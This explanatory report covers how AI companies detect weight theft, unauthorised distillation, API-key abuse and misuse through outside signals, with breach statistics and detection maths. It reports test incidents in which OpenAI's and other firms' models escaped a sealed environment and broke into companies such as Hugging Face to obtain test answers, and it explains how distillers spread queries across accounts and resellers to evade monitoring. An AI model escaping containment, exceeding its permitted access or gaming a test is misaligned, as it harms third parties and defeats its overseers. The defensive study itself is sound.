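# Detecting theft or misuse of AI models through external signals

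## What can be taken from an AI company, and what counts as an outside signal?

External signals of AI model theft or misuse are evidence that arises outside the internal systems of the company that owns the model. Examples include odd traffic on the customer interface, a customer's unexpected bill, a complaint from a company under attack, and a rival product that behaves suspiciously like the original. Owners also monitor their own networks, machines, storage and staff accounts for signs of intrusion or copying. This internal monitoring does not catch everything, and some kinds of copying never touch the systems it covers, so owners rely partly on external signals.

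In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. The models got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI agent system without saying whose. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged strange activity in its research systems, but the alert did not point to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had stored elsewhere and reported them to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them while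 responding to its own break-in. Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies that reply as the moment OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

### Four harms

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is the most complete loss its owner can suffer, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the owner. Companies that sell access usually keep the weights on their own or a partner's servers. Customers send requests and receive answers through an interface called an API, and the owner can log each request, charge for it, refuse it or close the account. In an October 2023 post quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, and that it gave third parties access through the API so that the weights stayed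 under control.

A thief who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the owner can't log its use or refuse requests. Exfiltration, the copying of data out of the owner's systems without permission, also leaves the original file in place, so no missing file alerts the owner. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy institute RAND, lists 38 distinct routes of attack and considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. A later RAND report deals with algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which are harder to protect than weights because they are not kept in one place. These insights are also worth stealing, but their theft leaves an outsider little to recognise, and it is not one of the four harms covered here.

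In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, to reproduce the teacher's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's owner forbids it. The student behaves like the teacher but has different weights, so the distiller gets an imitation rather than the original model that a thief would get by stealing the weights. The distiller can get everything it needs by sending requests through the API, without breaking into the owner's network.

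Stolen-access abuse, which security researchers often call LLMjacking, means using someone else's API key, account or exposed model server. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, drawing on research by the security firm Symantec, reports that attackers look for model servers left open to the internet, gateways to a company's paid accounts, and hastily built test systems. The attackers stay anonymous and avoid providers' account bans, while the key's owner or the server's operator pays for the usage. To the company that owns the model, the abuse may look like a sudden rise in a legitimate customer's usage.

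Harmful use doesn't require theft. A paying customer may use an AI service to commit crimes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, attackers were increasingly using AI for reconnaissance, for manipulating people and for writing malware. The owner's own model may also act outside its limits, with no customer involved. OpenAI's case was an example, as were the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three companies during security tests, described in BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). In both kinds of harmful use, the damage falls on a third party, who may notice it before the owner does.

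One event can involve several harms. The tool that Symantec studied used hijacked models to plan and carry out further break-ins, which is both stolen-access abuse and harmful use. A distiller could also use stolen keys. The categories are still worth separating because each harm leaves traces in different places.

### Where the signals arise

Some signals appear at the service boundary, in the API traffic, sign-ups and payments of people using the product. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Anthropic also found accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised AI companies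 to get better at spotting unusual prompts, accounts, networks and usage patterns, according to MeriTalk. These boundary signals are especially useful because the company can examine them at any time without anyone else's help.

Other parties supply a different sort of evidence because each knows something the owner cannot see. A customer knows it never made the API calls on its bill, and a bank knows that a card was stolen. The victim of an attack has the traces the attacker left, and a partner may see the same suspicious accounts on its own platform. Researchers and police come across stolen goods in the course of other work. The thief may also contact the owner. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly study of break-ins that the Google-owned security firm investigates, has a separate category for victims who learn of an intrusion from the attacker, typically through a ransom note.

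Testing partners also belong on this list. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular, which checks the safety of AI systems. Irregular told all the affected AI companies about the underlying problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

The weakness of such reports is that someone else has to notice the problem, work out whom to contact, and decide to do so. In Anthropic's three cases, neither Anthropic nor the companies whose systems its models had entered had noticed, so the companies could not complain. Hugging Face noticed quickly but could not have contacted OpenAI, because it did not know whose models they were.

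In principle, anyone can find the remaining signals, which include a leaked file of weights, a product whose outputs resemble the original's too closely, and a rival model with an unexplained jump in ability. Such evidence often confirms a suspicion that began elsewhere. For example, Anthropic traced one distillation campaign to the Chinese developer MiniMax using technical details of the requests, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product roadmap. On their own, these signals tend to come late, because the copy has to surface before anyone can examine it.

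The table shows where each harm is most likely to leave evidence.

| Harm | At the service boundary | From other parties | In the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Usually nothing, since the copy runs elsewhere | Ransom note; tip from police, a partner or a researcher | Leaked files; a product that behaves like the original |
| Unauthorised distillation | Repetitive prompts, coordinated accounts, shared payment methods | Partner that sees the same accounts | Rival model with similar outputs; timing of its release |
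| Stolen-access abuse | Sudden change in a customer's usage | Customer who disputes a bill; bank; researcher's decoy server | Keys exposed in public files |
| Harmful use | Requests for help with attacks; nothing if the owner's own model is at fault | Attacked company; testing partner | Malware that calls on the model while it runs |

Weight theft (the top left cell) harms the owner most, but the owner's best-placed outside signal usually doesn't reveal it.

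### Is API traffic inside or outside?

Boundary signals are hard to classify. An outsider writes the prompts, opens the accounts and picks the payment card, but the record of that behaviour is in the owner's logs, and the owner's staff find it. Mandiant counts a detection as internal when an organisation discovers a compromise independently, for instance through an alert from its own security equipment. It counts a notification as external when somebody else tells the organisation about the compromise. By those definitions, a company that finds a distillation campaign in its API logs has made an internal detection.

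This makes sense for a breach study, since Mandiant wants to know whether victims find intruders themselves or hear about them from someone else. It is much less helpful for comparing outside signals with internal monitoring. An owner may have one tool to detect an intruder copying files from a storage server and another to detect strange patterns among paying customers. These tools monitor different activity and fail for different reasons. Even if the first works well, it may detect nothing during a distillation campaign, because nobody has broken in.

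From here on, "external signal" means evidence that originates outside the owner's internal systems, even if the owner's logs record it. API traffic, sign-ups and payments count as external. Alerts from the owner's networks, machines, storage and staff accounts count as internal monitoring. Mandiant's finding that 52% of victims in 2025 detected the intrusion themselves doesn't measure how often external signals, in this wider sense, come first, because a victim's own detection can start from an external signal.

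Some cases involve both internal and external signals, including the opening one. OpenAI said in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alarm on 19 July, but the connection to the victim came from outside, through Hugging Face's reply. Anthropic found the break-ins in its own records, but it went looking only because OpenAI had announced an incident the week before. When an outside event prompts the owner to check its own files, the event counts as the signal and the files as confirmation.

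### Delay and error

Detection lag is the time from the start of a theft or misuse to when the owner learns of it. If someone starts spending on a stolen bank card on Monday and the cardholder notices on Thursday, the lag is three days. Real incidents often have more than one possible start and end point, so any quoted lag should state which ones it uses. The intrusion at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own models on 20 July, a lag of nine days. The lag is eight days if it ends at the internal alarm instead, or twelve if it starts on 8 July, when the models first reached the public internet.

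The date an incident becomes public is a poor substitute for the date the company learned of it. Gemini's break-ins happened in May and became public in September. If Google first learned of them from Irregular in late July, it took about two months to find out, and the rest of the delay was between Google learning of them and the public learning of them.

Security firms measure something narrower called dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in the victim's systems before detection. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days. Dwell time does not strictly apply to a distiller who never entered those systems. Averages of either measure also leave out thefts that nobody has discovered yet.

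A fast detector is of little use if its alarms are usually false. Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of real cases it catches, so a smoke alarm that sounds in 95 of 100 real fires has a true positive rate of 95%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. If the same alarm goes off on 2 of 100 evenings of ordinary cooking, its false positive rate is 2%. Making a detector more sensitive normally raises both rates.

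A low false positive rate can still swamp an owner when real cases are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service has a million accounts, that 100 of them are distilling, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 95 distillers. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent accounts, which is 9,999 of them. The chance that a flagged account is guilty is then

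95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%,

or less than one in a hundred. To make the odds roughly even, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%, one innocent account in ten thousand. This is why an owner who means to close accounts automatically needs a far stricter detector than one who only wants a list for staff to look through.

Tests of whether one model derives from another often report a p-value instead, which is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the innocent explanation were true. If the innocent explanation is that a coin is fair, ten heads in ten flips give a p-value of about 0.001, because a fair coin does this about once in 1,024 attempts. For a suspect model, the innocent explanation is usually that its developer trained it independently, so a small p-value means independent training would rarely produce so close a match.

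A p-value of 0.001 means that an innocent model would produce a result at least this extreme about once in 1,000 tests, not that the suspect has a one in 1,000 chance of being innocent. An owner who checks 1,000 independently trained models against that threshold should expect about one to be wrongly flagged by chance. The calculation also depends on correctly estimating how similar models can be without copying. Two developers who trained on much the same public text may produce similar models independently, and a test that ignores this will give misleadingly small p-values.

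## How long do data breaches go unnoticed, and who notices them first?

Too few thefts of AI models are known to give a reliable average for how long they go undetected. Ordinary computer break-ins are far more common, and security companies have measured their detection times for years. Their surveys provide the best available estimates of how long an intruder could stay in an AI company's systems, although two of the most prominent figures differ by a factor of more than ten.

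### How long intruders stay

*M-Trends 2026* reports a median dwell time of 14 days for targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants investigated in 2025, meaning that about half the victims learned of the intruder within two weeks. The median has risen slightly, from 10 days in 2023 and 11 in 2024, but it is still far below the 2015 median of 146 days.

The latest rise occurred because slightly fewer victims found the intruder within a week and more took between a week and six months. Mandiant thinks the likely cause is the number of cases involving spies or North Korean IT workers, who get hired for remote jobs under false identities. Both want to stay for a long time without causing a crisis, and both had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024.

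Some intrusions last much longer than that. Those involving BRICKSTORM, malware that gives an attacker a hidden way back in, lasted 393 days on average. Attackers install it on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so after 393 days they have lost the records of roughly the first 300 days. The median espionage case lasts 122 days, so more than half of espionage victims also discover the intrusion after its earliest logs have expired.

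Mandiant warns that victims with missing logs can't tell how the attacker got in or how far the intrusion reached. An AI company without those logs might confirm an intrusion but not know whether the intruder copied the model weights. Missing logs probably distort the dwell times too, since an intrusion looks shorter than it was if investigators date it from the earliest surviving trace.

IBM's yearly study of data breaches gives a much longer time. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, with 183 to identify it and 64 to contain it. For the study, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions about breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

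Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) lists several weaknesses that the researchers acknowledge. They chose the sample by judgement rather than at random, it leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and they did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that accepted. The lean towards mature programmes would tend to make the 183-day figure too low for organisations in general, but nobody knows whether the other weaknesses make it too low or too high.

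A third survey, Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), reports a median dwell time of three days, much lower than either of the other figures. It draws on 661 cases that the security firm handled between November 2024 and October 2025.

| | Mandiant | Sophos | IBM study, via SecureWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Targeted attacks investigated in 2025 | 661 selected cases, mostly at smaller organisations | Breaches at 602 organisations |
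| Where the dates come from | Investigations | Investigations | Interviews |
| Type of average | Median | Median | Mean |
| Time to detection | 14 days | 3 days | 183 days |
| Time to containment | Not part of the measure | Not part of the measure | 247 days |

### Why the figures differ

The two figures differ partly because they measure different periods. Mandiant's 14-day dwell time ends when the victim detects the intruder, while IBM's 247 days end when the victim has contained the breach. IBM's comparable figure for detection alone is 183 days, which is still thirteen times as long as Mandiant's.

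The average time to discover a breach can depend heavily on whether it is a median or a mean. Suppose five companies discover breaches after 2, 5, 14, 60 and 839 days. The median, or middle value, is 14 days. The mean, which is the total divided by five, is 184 days, and almost all of that comes from one company. If that company had taken 200 days instead, the mean would fall to about 56 days and the median would stay at 14.

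Real lags can have this lopsided shape too, with many short cases and a few extremely long ones. Statisticians often describe such data with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lags follow the familiar bell curve. A number called sigma sets the spread. With a median of 14 days and a sigma of 2.27, about two-thirds of breaches last between a day and a half and 136 days. The mean is

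14 × e^(2.27² ÷ 2) ≈ 14 × 13.15 ≈ 184 days.

About 13% of the breaches in this example go unnoticed for longer than the mean, but they account for 87% of the total days unnoticed. The sigma of 2.27 was chosen to bring the mean close to IBM's figure and does not come from either survey's data. The example shows only that a median of 14 days and a mean of 183 days could describe the same set of breaches.

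The different averages may also help explain why the two surveys show different amounts of progress. Mandiant's median fell by about 90% between 2015 and 2025. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives the mean time to identify a breach as 191 days in 2017, 212 in 2021 and 181 in 2025. The 2026 figure of 183 is only eight days lower than the 2017 figure. If defenders got much faster at catching ordinary intruders but no faster at catching the stealthiest, the median would fall sharply and the mean would change little.

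The surveys also cover different events. According to *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026), malicious attacks caused only 55% of the breaches in the latest IBM study, while human error caused 23% and IT failures 22%. The previous year, IBM found that organisations took 162 days to identify an insider's mistake and 167 to identify a system error, against 192 for phishing and 194 for a malicious insider. Excluding the accidents would therefore raise IBM's mean and widen the gap with Mandiant.

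The time a breach goes unnoticed varies with the type of victim, even within one company's data. Sophos separates customers whose systems it monitors continuously from organisations that called in its incident-response team. The median was two days for monitored customers and five for the others, or six if ransomware cases are left out. Monitored customers supplied 69% of the cases, which pulls the overall median of three days closer to theirs. Because 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, that overall figure may be a poor guide for a large AI company.

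No public dataset measures the same breaches both ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from using a mean rather than a median and how much comes from differences between the victims. The median describes a typical intrusion. If the damage grows with each day an intruder stays, the mean is the better guide to expected losses because it gives the rare long cases their full weight.

### Who notices first

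Victims find about half of discovered breaches themselves. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the first evidence came from inside the organisation in 52% of cases, from an outside party in 34% and from the attacker in 14%. A year earlier, internal sources and outside parties had each provided the first evidence in 43% of cases.

In IBM's 2025 edition, organisations' own security teams and tools identified 50% of breaches, up from 42% in the 2024 edition and 33% in the 2023 edition. Well-meaning third parties, such as security researchers, police and consultants, identified 31%, and attackers disclosed the remaining 19%. The 2025 edition covers breaches from March 2024 to February 2025, so the closest comparison is Mandiant's internal share for 2024, which was lower at 43%. The two surveys use very different methods, but both found that internal detection was improving and that roughly half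 of victims learned of the breach from someone else.

Breaches that outsiders report tend to go unnoticed for longer than those that victims find themselves. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives Mandiant's 2025 medians as nine days for internal detection and 25 days for external notification. The headline numbers in Mandiant's executive edition don't include this split, but it is close to the 2024 figures from Google Cloud, which includes Mandiant: ten days for internal detection, 26 for external notification and five when the attacker announced the breach.

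The overall median rose from 11 days to 14, even though the internal and external medians each fell by a day and the faster internal group grew. This can happen because the median of a whole group doesn't follow directly from the medians of its parts. Breaches that attackers announced may have gone unnoticed for longer, or more of the internal detections may have taken a little longer than nine days. Without the full distributions, the one-day improvements are weak evidence that either kind of detection became faster.

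### Are outsiders slow?

The medians of nine days for internal detection and 25 days for external notification describe different intrusions. An external notification counts as the first evidence only if internal monitoring hasn't already found the intruder, so the externally reported cases are ones that monitoring had missed. We therefore can't conclude from the medians that outsiders take almost three times as long to notice an intrusion.

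Suppose there are 50 noisy intrusions and 50 quiet ones. Internal monitoring catches the noisy ones after nine days, and outsiders would have reported them after 12. Monitoring would need 200 days to catch the quiet ones, but outsiders report them after 25. A survey would show a median of nine days for internal detection and 25 for external notification. Outsiders would look slower, even though they reported each quiet intrusion 175 days before monitoring would have caught it.

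A researcher or police force might also learn of an intrusion in its first week and spend the next two weeks working out whom to tell. A median of 25 days could therefore reflect prompt warnings about well-hidden intruders or late warnings about obvious ones. To separate the two, a survey would have to record when the outsider first had the evidence, as well as when the victim heard about it.

IBM's figures suggest a much smaller difference. In the 2025 edition, organisations' own teams took a mean of 172 days to identify a breach, and third parties took roughly one to three weeks longer. When attackers disclosed the breach, the mean was 183 days. A few very long cases could skew these means and hide a larger difference between typical breaches.

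For 2026, Underhill reports that internal teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than "external providers". That phrase suggests security firms working for the victim, and the figure includes the time taken to contain the breach, so it doesn't measure how quickly outsiders with no connection to the victim notice one.

### Breaches nobody has found yet

These surveys leave out breaches that nobody has found yet. Those are likely to be the longer ones, and leaving them out can make an average much shorter.

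Suppose thieves strike at a steady rate over 365 days, and each undiscovered theft has the same small chance of discovery every day. The lags then follow an exponential distribution. Let their true average be 180 days. A theft on 1 January has a whole year to come to light and an 87% chance of doing so by 31 December. A theft on 1 December has 30 days and a 15% chance. Across the year, the share of thefts found by the end is

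1 − (180 ÷ 365) × (1 − e^(−365 ÷ 180)) ≈ 57%.

Statistics that count only discovered thefts make detection look faster than it is, because a theft counted at the end of the year can't have taken longer to discover than the time since it happened. Suppose thefts take about 180 days to discover on average, and 57% of a year's thefts are discovered by the end of that year. Those would have taken only about 87 days on average, less than half the true figure, while the other 43% would take about 305 days.

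Mandiant's survey avoids the worst of this problem because it selects cases by the date of the investigation. It includes intrusions that lasted more than a year, since an investigation in 2025 can uncover one that began in 2023.

IBM's study may be more likely to miss breaches that take a long time to identify. According to Emerging Europe, it covers breaches that occurred between March 2025 and February 2026. If those dates refer to when the breaches began, a breach from February 2026 that took the average 183 days to identify would have been discovered in August, after IBM published the results on 29 July. If they refer to when organisations discovered the breaches, the problem is much smaller.

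Selecting by discovery date still underestimates the lag to some extent when a crime is becoming more common, because recent thefts outnumber old ones and a recent theft that has already been discovered must have had a short lag. If thefts in the example had been doubling every year, those discovered in any one year would have a mean lag of about 134 days rather than 180. Neither method counts thefts that nobody discovers.

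This makes early figures on AI model theft especially hard to trust. A company that trained its first valuable model a year ago can't yet have discovered a theft that takes two years to notice. If the few thefts it knows about were discovered quickly, that may only be because the slow discoveries haven't happened yet.

### Which figures carry over to AI models

Distillers never have to break in, so dwell times are mainly a guide to the theft of weights. The closest match is the median of 122 days for espionage, because a government or rival that wants to run a stolen model gains nothing by announcing the theft and can move slowly. The median for North Korean IT workers, also 122 days, shows how long somebody can misuse a real job and real login details before an employer notices. It is an imperfect guide to theft by a trusted researcher, who may have had legitimate access for years and might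 copy the weights in a single session. In that case, the lag should be counted from the copying and not from the first day at work. IBM's mean of 194 days to identify a malicious insider, from its 2025 edition, covers this group more directly, but it can't be compared with Mandiant's median.

A company may also find the intruder too late to prevent the theft. In Sophos' cases, data left the victim's systems a median of about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before the victim detected it. For a company trying to protect weights, those two hours matter more than the total dwell time, because the thief keeps the copy after losing access. Sophos also couldn't identify the attacker in 84% of its data-theft cases. Its investigators often see thieves enter quietly, take data and leave without contacting the victim.

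Ransomware figures are a poor guide to weight theft because ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid. Mandiant found that attackers were the first to tell victims in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases. These announcements make intrusions look shorter than they would be if the thieves stayed silent, as the five-day median for 2024 shows. If the cases that attackers announced are excluded from Mandiant's 2025 figures, victims detected about 60% of the remaining intrusions themselves and learned of the other 40% from outsiders. That split is a better starting point for weight theft, but it still leaves out thefts that nobody noticed.

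IBM's questions about AI systems concern a different problem from the theft of a developer's model. Its *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one in five organisations in the 2026 study suffered an attack on an AI model or application. Most of these organisations were not AI developers. The incident types that Emerging Europe lists include manipulated prompts, reconstructed training data and misconfigured cloud services, but stolen weights are not a separate category.

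A thief who took a model's weights to extort money from its owner would be an exception. The ransomware figures would then apply, and the owner would probably hear about the theft from the thief within days or weeks.

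## How can unusual API traffic show that a model is being copied?

A developer who distils a model has to get every training example from the owner's servers or a partner's. The API logs therefore record the copying, mixed in with ordinary customers' requests. To find it, owners look for oddities in single requests, then in accounts, then in groups of accounts, and finally try to work out who controls those groups.

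### A single request

A model's owner can record the text, time, account and network address of every request. A few requests look suspicious on their own. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic uses classifiers to find attempts to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning, which someone copying the model can use to train another model to solve problems. But students and programmers also ask for the reasoning behind an answer, so even a request for reasoning is weak evidence of copying.

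Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, found that a single request reveals little about whether a model is being copied. They took queries from four published methods for copying language models. Many of the queries came from Wikipedia text, reading-comprehension exercises or medical topics. The researchers tested two detectors that score one text at a time and had performed well at finding unusual texts in earlier research. Given one copying query and one innocent query, the better detector would identify the copying query 70.1% of the time. The other would do so 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

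### A single account

An account's activity over days or weeks is more revealing. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies collected answers from American models in bulk to train their own. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists five warning signs from the advisory. The table adds the likely reason for each sign and an example of an innocent customer who might show it.

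| Warning sign | Why harvesting produces it | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock with no idle periods | A script collects answers while people sleep | A company that runs AI agents overnight |
| Usage out of proportion to the subscription | On a flat fee, each extra answer is free, so a harvester uses the whole allowance | A very heavy user |
| A new account at maximum use almost at once | The harvester's software is ready before the account opens | An established customer who opens another account |
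| Coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts | One program shares out the work | A company that spreads a job over several of its own keys |
| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | An account changes hands, or a reseller reroutes its traffic | A traveller, or an office with a new network |

Each sign depends on a difference between people and scripts, or between customers who want answers and those who want data. Someone who uses a chatbot only during a 40-hour working week leaves the account idle for the other 128 hours. A harvester who did that would need about four times as many accounts to gather the same data as one collecting around the clock. The agencies also found that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which would explain why some personal accounts have as much traffic as a business.

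These signs work best against campaigns that send many requests from each account. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) contrasts two campaigns that Anthropic reported. One sent several hundred requests per account per day, while the other passed on real customers' requests and sent about six. A daily cap might stop the first campaign, but a cap low enough to stop the second would also block many office workers, who send more than six requests a day.

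### Rare offenders and false alarms

In the earlier example, 1 account in 10,000 was distilling the model, and the detector had a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Only about 0.9% of its flags were correct. Raising the true positive rate to 99% increases that share to only about 1%, because false alarms still outnumber correct flags by about a hundred to one.

Odds make it easier to see what does help. Before any flag, the odds that an account is harvesting are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which here is 99. The new odds are

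99 × (1 ÷ 9,999) ≈ 1 to 101.

A second flag from an equally good detector would multiply the odds by 99 again, making them roughly even. A third would make them about 97 to 1. These figures hold only if the detectors' errors are independent. A company that runs agents overnight might trigger the warnings for both round-the-clock use and heavy use, and the second warning would add little evidence.

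Lowering the false positive rate also helps. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a rate below 0.1% for classifiers that already ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts. If that figure is the share of innocent accounts that the classifiers flag, a service with a million innocent customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them, and at exactly 0.1%, about 9% of the flags in the example would be right. If it is instead the share of bans that hit innocent customers, fewer than one ban in a thousand is a mistake.

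### Why groups are easier to catch

Signals too weak to identify a single account can still identify a large group. Suppose a detector scores every account, and harvesters score on average only 0.1 higher than innocent accounts, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that flags 1% of innocent accounts would flag only 1.3% of harvesters, so the score is useless for judging a single account.

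The average of many independent scores varies much less than a single score does. Its standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of the number of accounts. For 2,500 harvesting accounts, the average is therefore

0.1 ÷ (1 ÷ √2,500) = 0.1 × 50 = 5

standard deviations above normal. An innocent group chosen in advance would score that high by chance about once in 3.5 million tries.

Real customers aren't fully independent, because they follow the same news and sit the same exams. Suppose every pair of innocent accounts has a correlation of just 0.01. The standard deviation of the group's average is then

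√((1 + 2,499 × 0.01) ÷ 2,500) ≈ 0.10

instead of 0.02, and the harvesters' average is only about one standard deviation above normal. An owner who ignores a correlation this small will treat an unremarkable result as near-certain proof.

The owner also has to choose the group without looking at the scores. In a population of a million innocent accounts with bell-shaped scores, the 2,500 highest scorers would average 3.1, far above the 0.1 in the example, only because the owner picked them for their high scores. Grouping accounts by evidence such as a shared bank card avoids this problem because that evidence doesn't depend on the scores.

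Grouping accounts wrongly can hide a campaign or harm innocent users. If the owner finds the 2,500 accounts but treats them as 25 separate groups of 100, each group scores only one standard deviation above normal and nobody investigates. If the owner mixes them with 2,500 innocent accounts, the score falls from 5 standard deviations to about 3.5. Adding just 50 innocent accounts lowers it only to 4.95, which is too small a drop to alert the owner to them. A high score is evidence that a group contains harvesters, but not that every member is one.

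### How owners find the groups

Payment details are often the simplest way to link accounts, since strangers rarely share a bank card, though a shared card may belong to an employer paying for hundreds of staff. Network addresses are weaker evidence because everyone in a university or office may appear to use the same one. Prompt wording can also connect accounts. According to Khilar, Anthropic linked the more than 3,500 accounts in its largest reported campaign because they all used one fixed prompt.

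A determined distiller can remove many of these links. Khilar's timing study therefore examines when each request arrives and when its answer finishes, which is harder to disguise. A campaign usually runs a fixed number of programs, each of which waits for one answer before sending the next request. Software called a dispatcher assigns each request to an account, so the accounts end up taking turns.

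Suppose eight such programs share 40 accounts, so that each account is busy a fifth of the time. If 40 independent customers were each busy a fifth of the time, the number busy at once would average eight but would wander between about three and 13. With the eight programs it stays close to eight, because whenever one account falls idle another starts work. Khilar measures this with the ratio

R = variance of the number of busy accounts ÷ sum of the variances of the separate accounts.

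For the independent customers, each account has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The 40 variances add up to 6.4, which is also the variance of the total, so R is 1. For the eight programs, the total barely varies, so R is close to 0.

Khilar tested the timing method on a purpose-built service with 742 account keys and on logs from a working AI service with 1,611 to 3,069 accounts. When a fifth of a pool's accounts were already known, the method ranked the rest above unrelated accounts 92% to 100% of the time, within 20 minutes, for several types of dispatcher. It also found two real pools in the working service's logs, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be relaying requests. The method did much worse without known accounts to start from, and a blind search failed to find pools that Khilar had planted in those logs.

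Timing is most useful after another detector has found part of a campaign. When one of Khilar's detectors, which examines the content of prompts, raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but these made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Timing could then help find the rest. Some ways of organising the traffic leave no timing trace, but they can cut a campaign's throughput to 55–61% of normal if the model's owner enforces tight usage limits.

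The owner can also slow a suspicious group of accounts at random times and check whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the timing is random, ordinary shifts in traffic or in what's popular can't explain a consistent pattern. In Khilar's simulations, this test caught every campaign that moved its work elsewhere, but it also flagged between 82% and 98% of innocent teams with backup accounts. The full test took twelve weeks.

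### From a group to a name

An owner can close a group of accounts without knowing who runs them. Naming the company behind them is harder, because the account holder is often a reseller. The American agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that resell access to American models and hide where the requests come from. These services run networks of fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". SecurityBrief UK reports that one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

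This mixing weakens every method described so far. The pool does share payments, machines and timing, so the grouping is correct, but many of the people whose requests pass through it have nothing to do with distillation. A reseller could also save the answers its customers receive and build a training set from ordinary questions, which would leave no strange prompts for the model's owner to find.

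The networks also use cloud platforms that sell access to the same models, so the model's owner may see only part of a campaign. The agencies want model developers, cloud companies and API platforms to share information including network addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns, according to Help Net Security. Four companies might each ignore 50 slightly odd accounts, but if they shared their data, they would have a group of 200.

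To identify who is behind a campaign, investigators need evidence that points beyond the reseller. Anthropic attributed one campaign by matching details attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior staff at a foreign laboratory, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*. Such a match is much more specific than a foreign network address, which may show only where the reseller rents its servers. It still needs supporting evidence, because employees can use a service for their own purposes and a rival could fake their details.

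### Detectors from images to chat logs

Early researchers assumed that a copier would use one account and send artificial queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector for models that classify images. For each new image from a customer, the detector measures the distance to the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class. With ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time made many of their images by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount, which produced spikes in the curve. Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector applies a standard statistical test and raises an alarm if they differ too much from a bell curve.

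On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a model that recognizes road signs, the setting that produced no false alarms missed one attack. A stricter setting caught it but raised many alarms when an innocent customer sent a series of photos of the same sign, as a self-driving car would while approaching it. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew how the detector worked would need three to ten times as many extra queries to get past it. They acknowledged that spreading the queries over enough accounts would defeat the detector.

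PRADA's other weakness was that it struggled to detect copiers who used ordinary images instead of artificial ones. *D-ADD* (2025) describes tests in which the copier sent pictures from an unrelated collection, such as images of clothing sent to a digit-recognition model, and PRADA could not reliably tell them from innocent traffic. PRADA also works poorly on text. When Liu and colleagues applied the original method to language queries, it flagged 51.6% of innocent customers and 49.0% of attackers.

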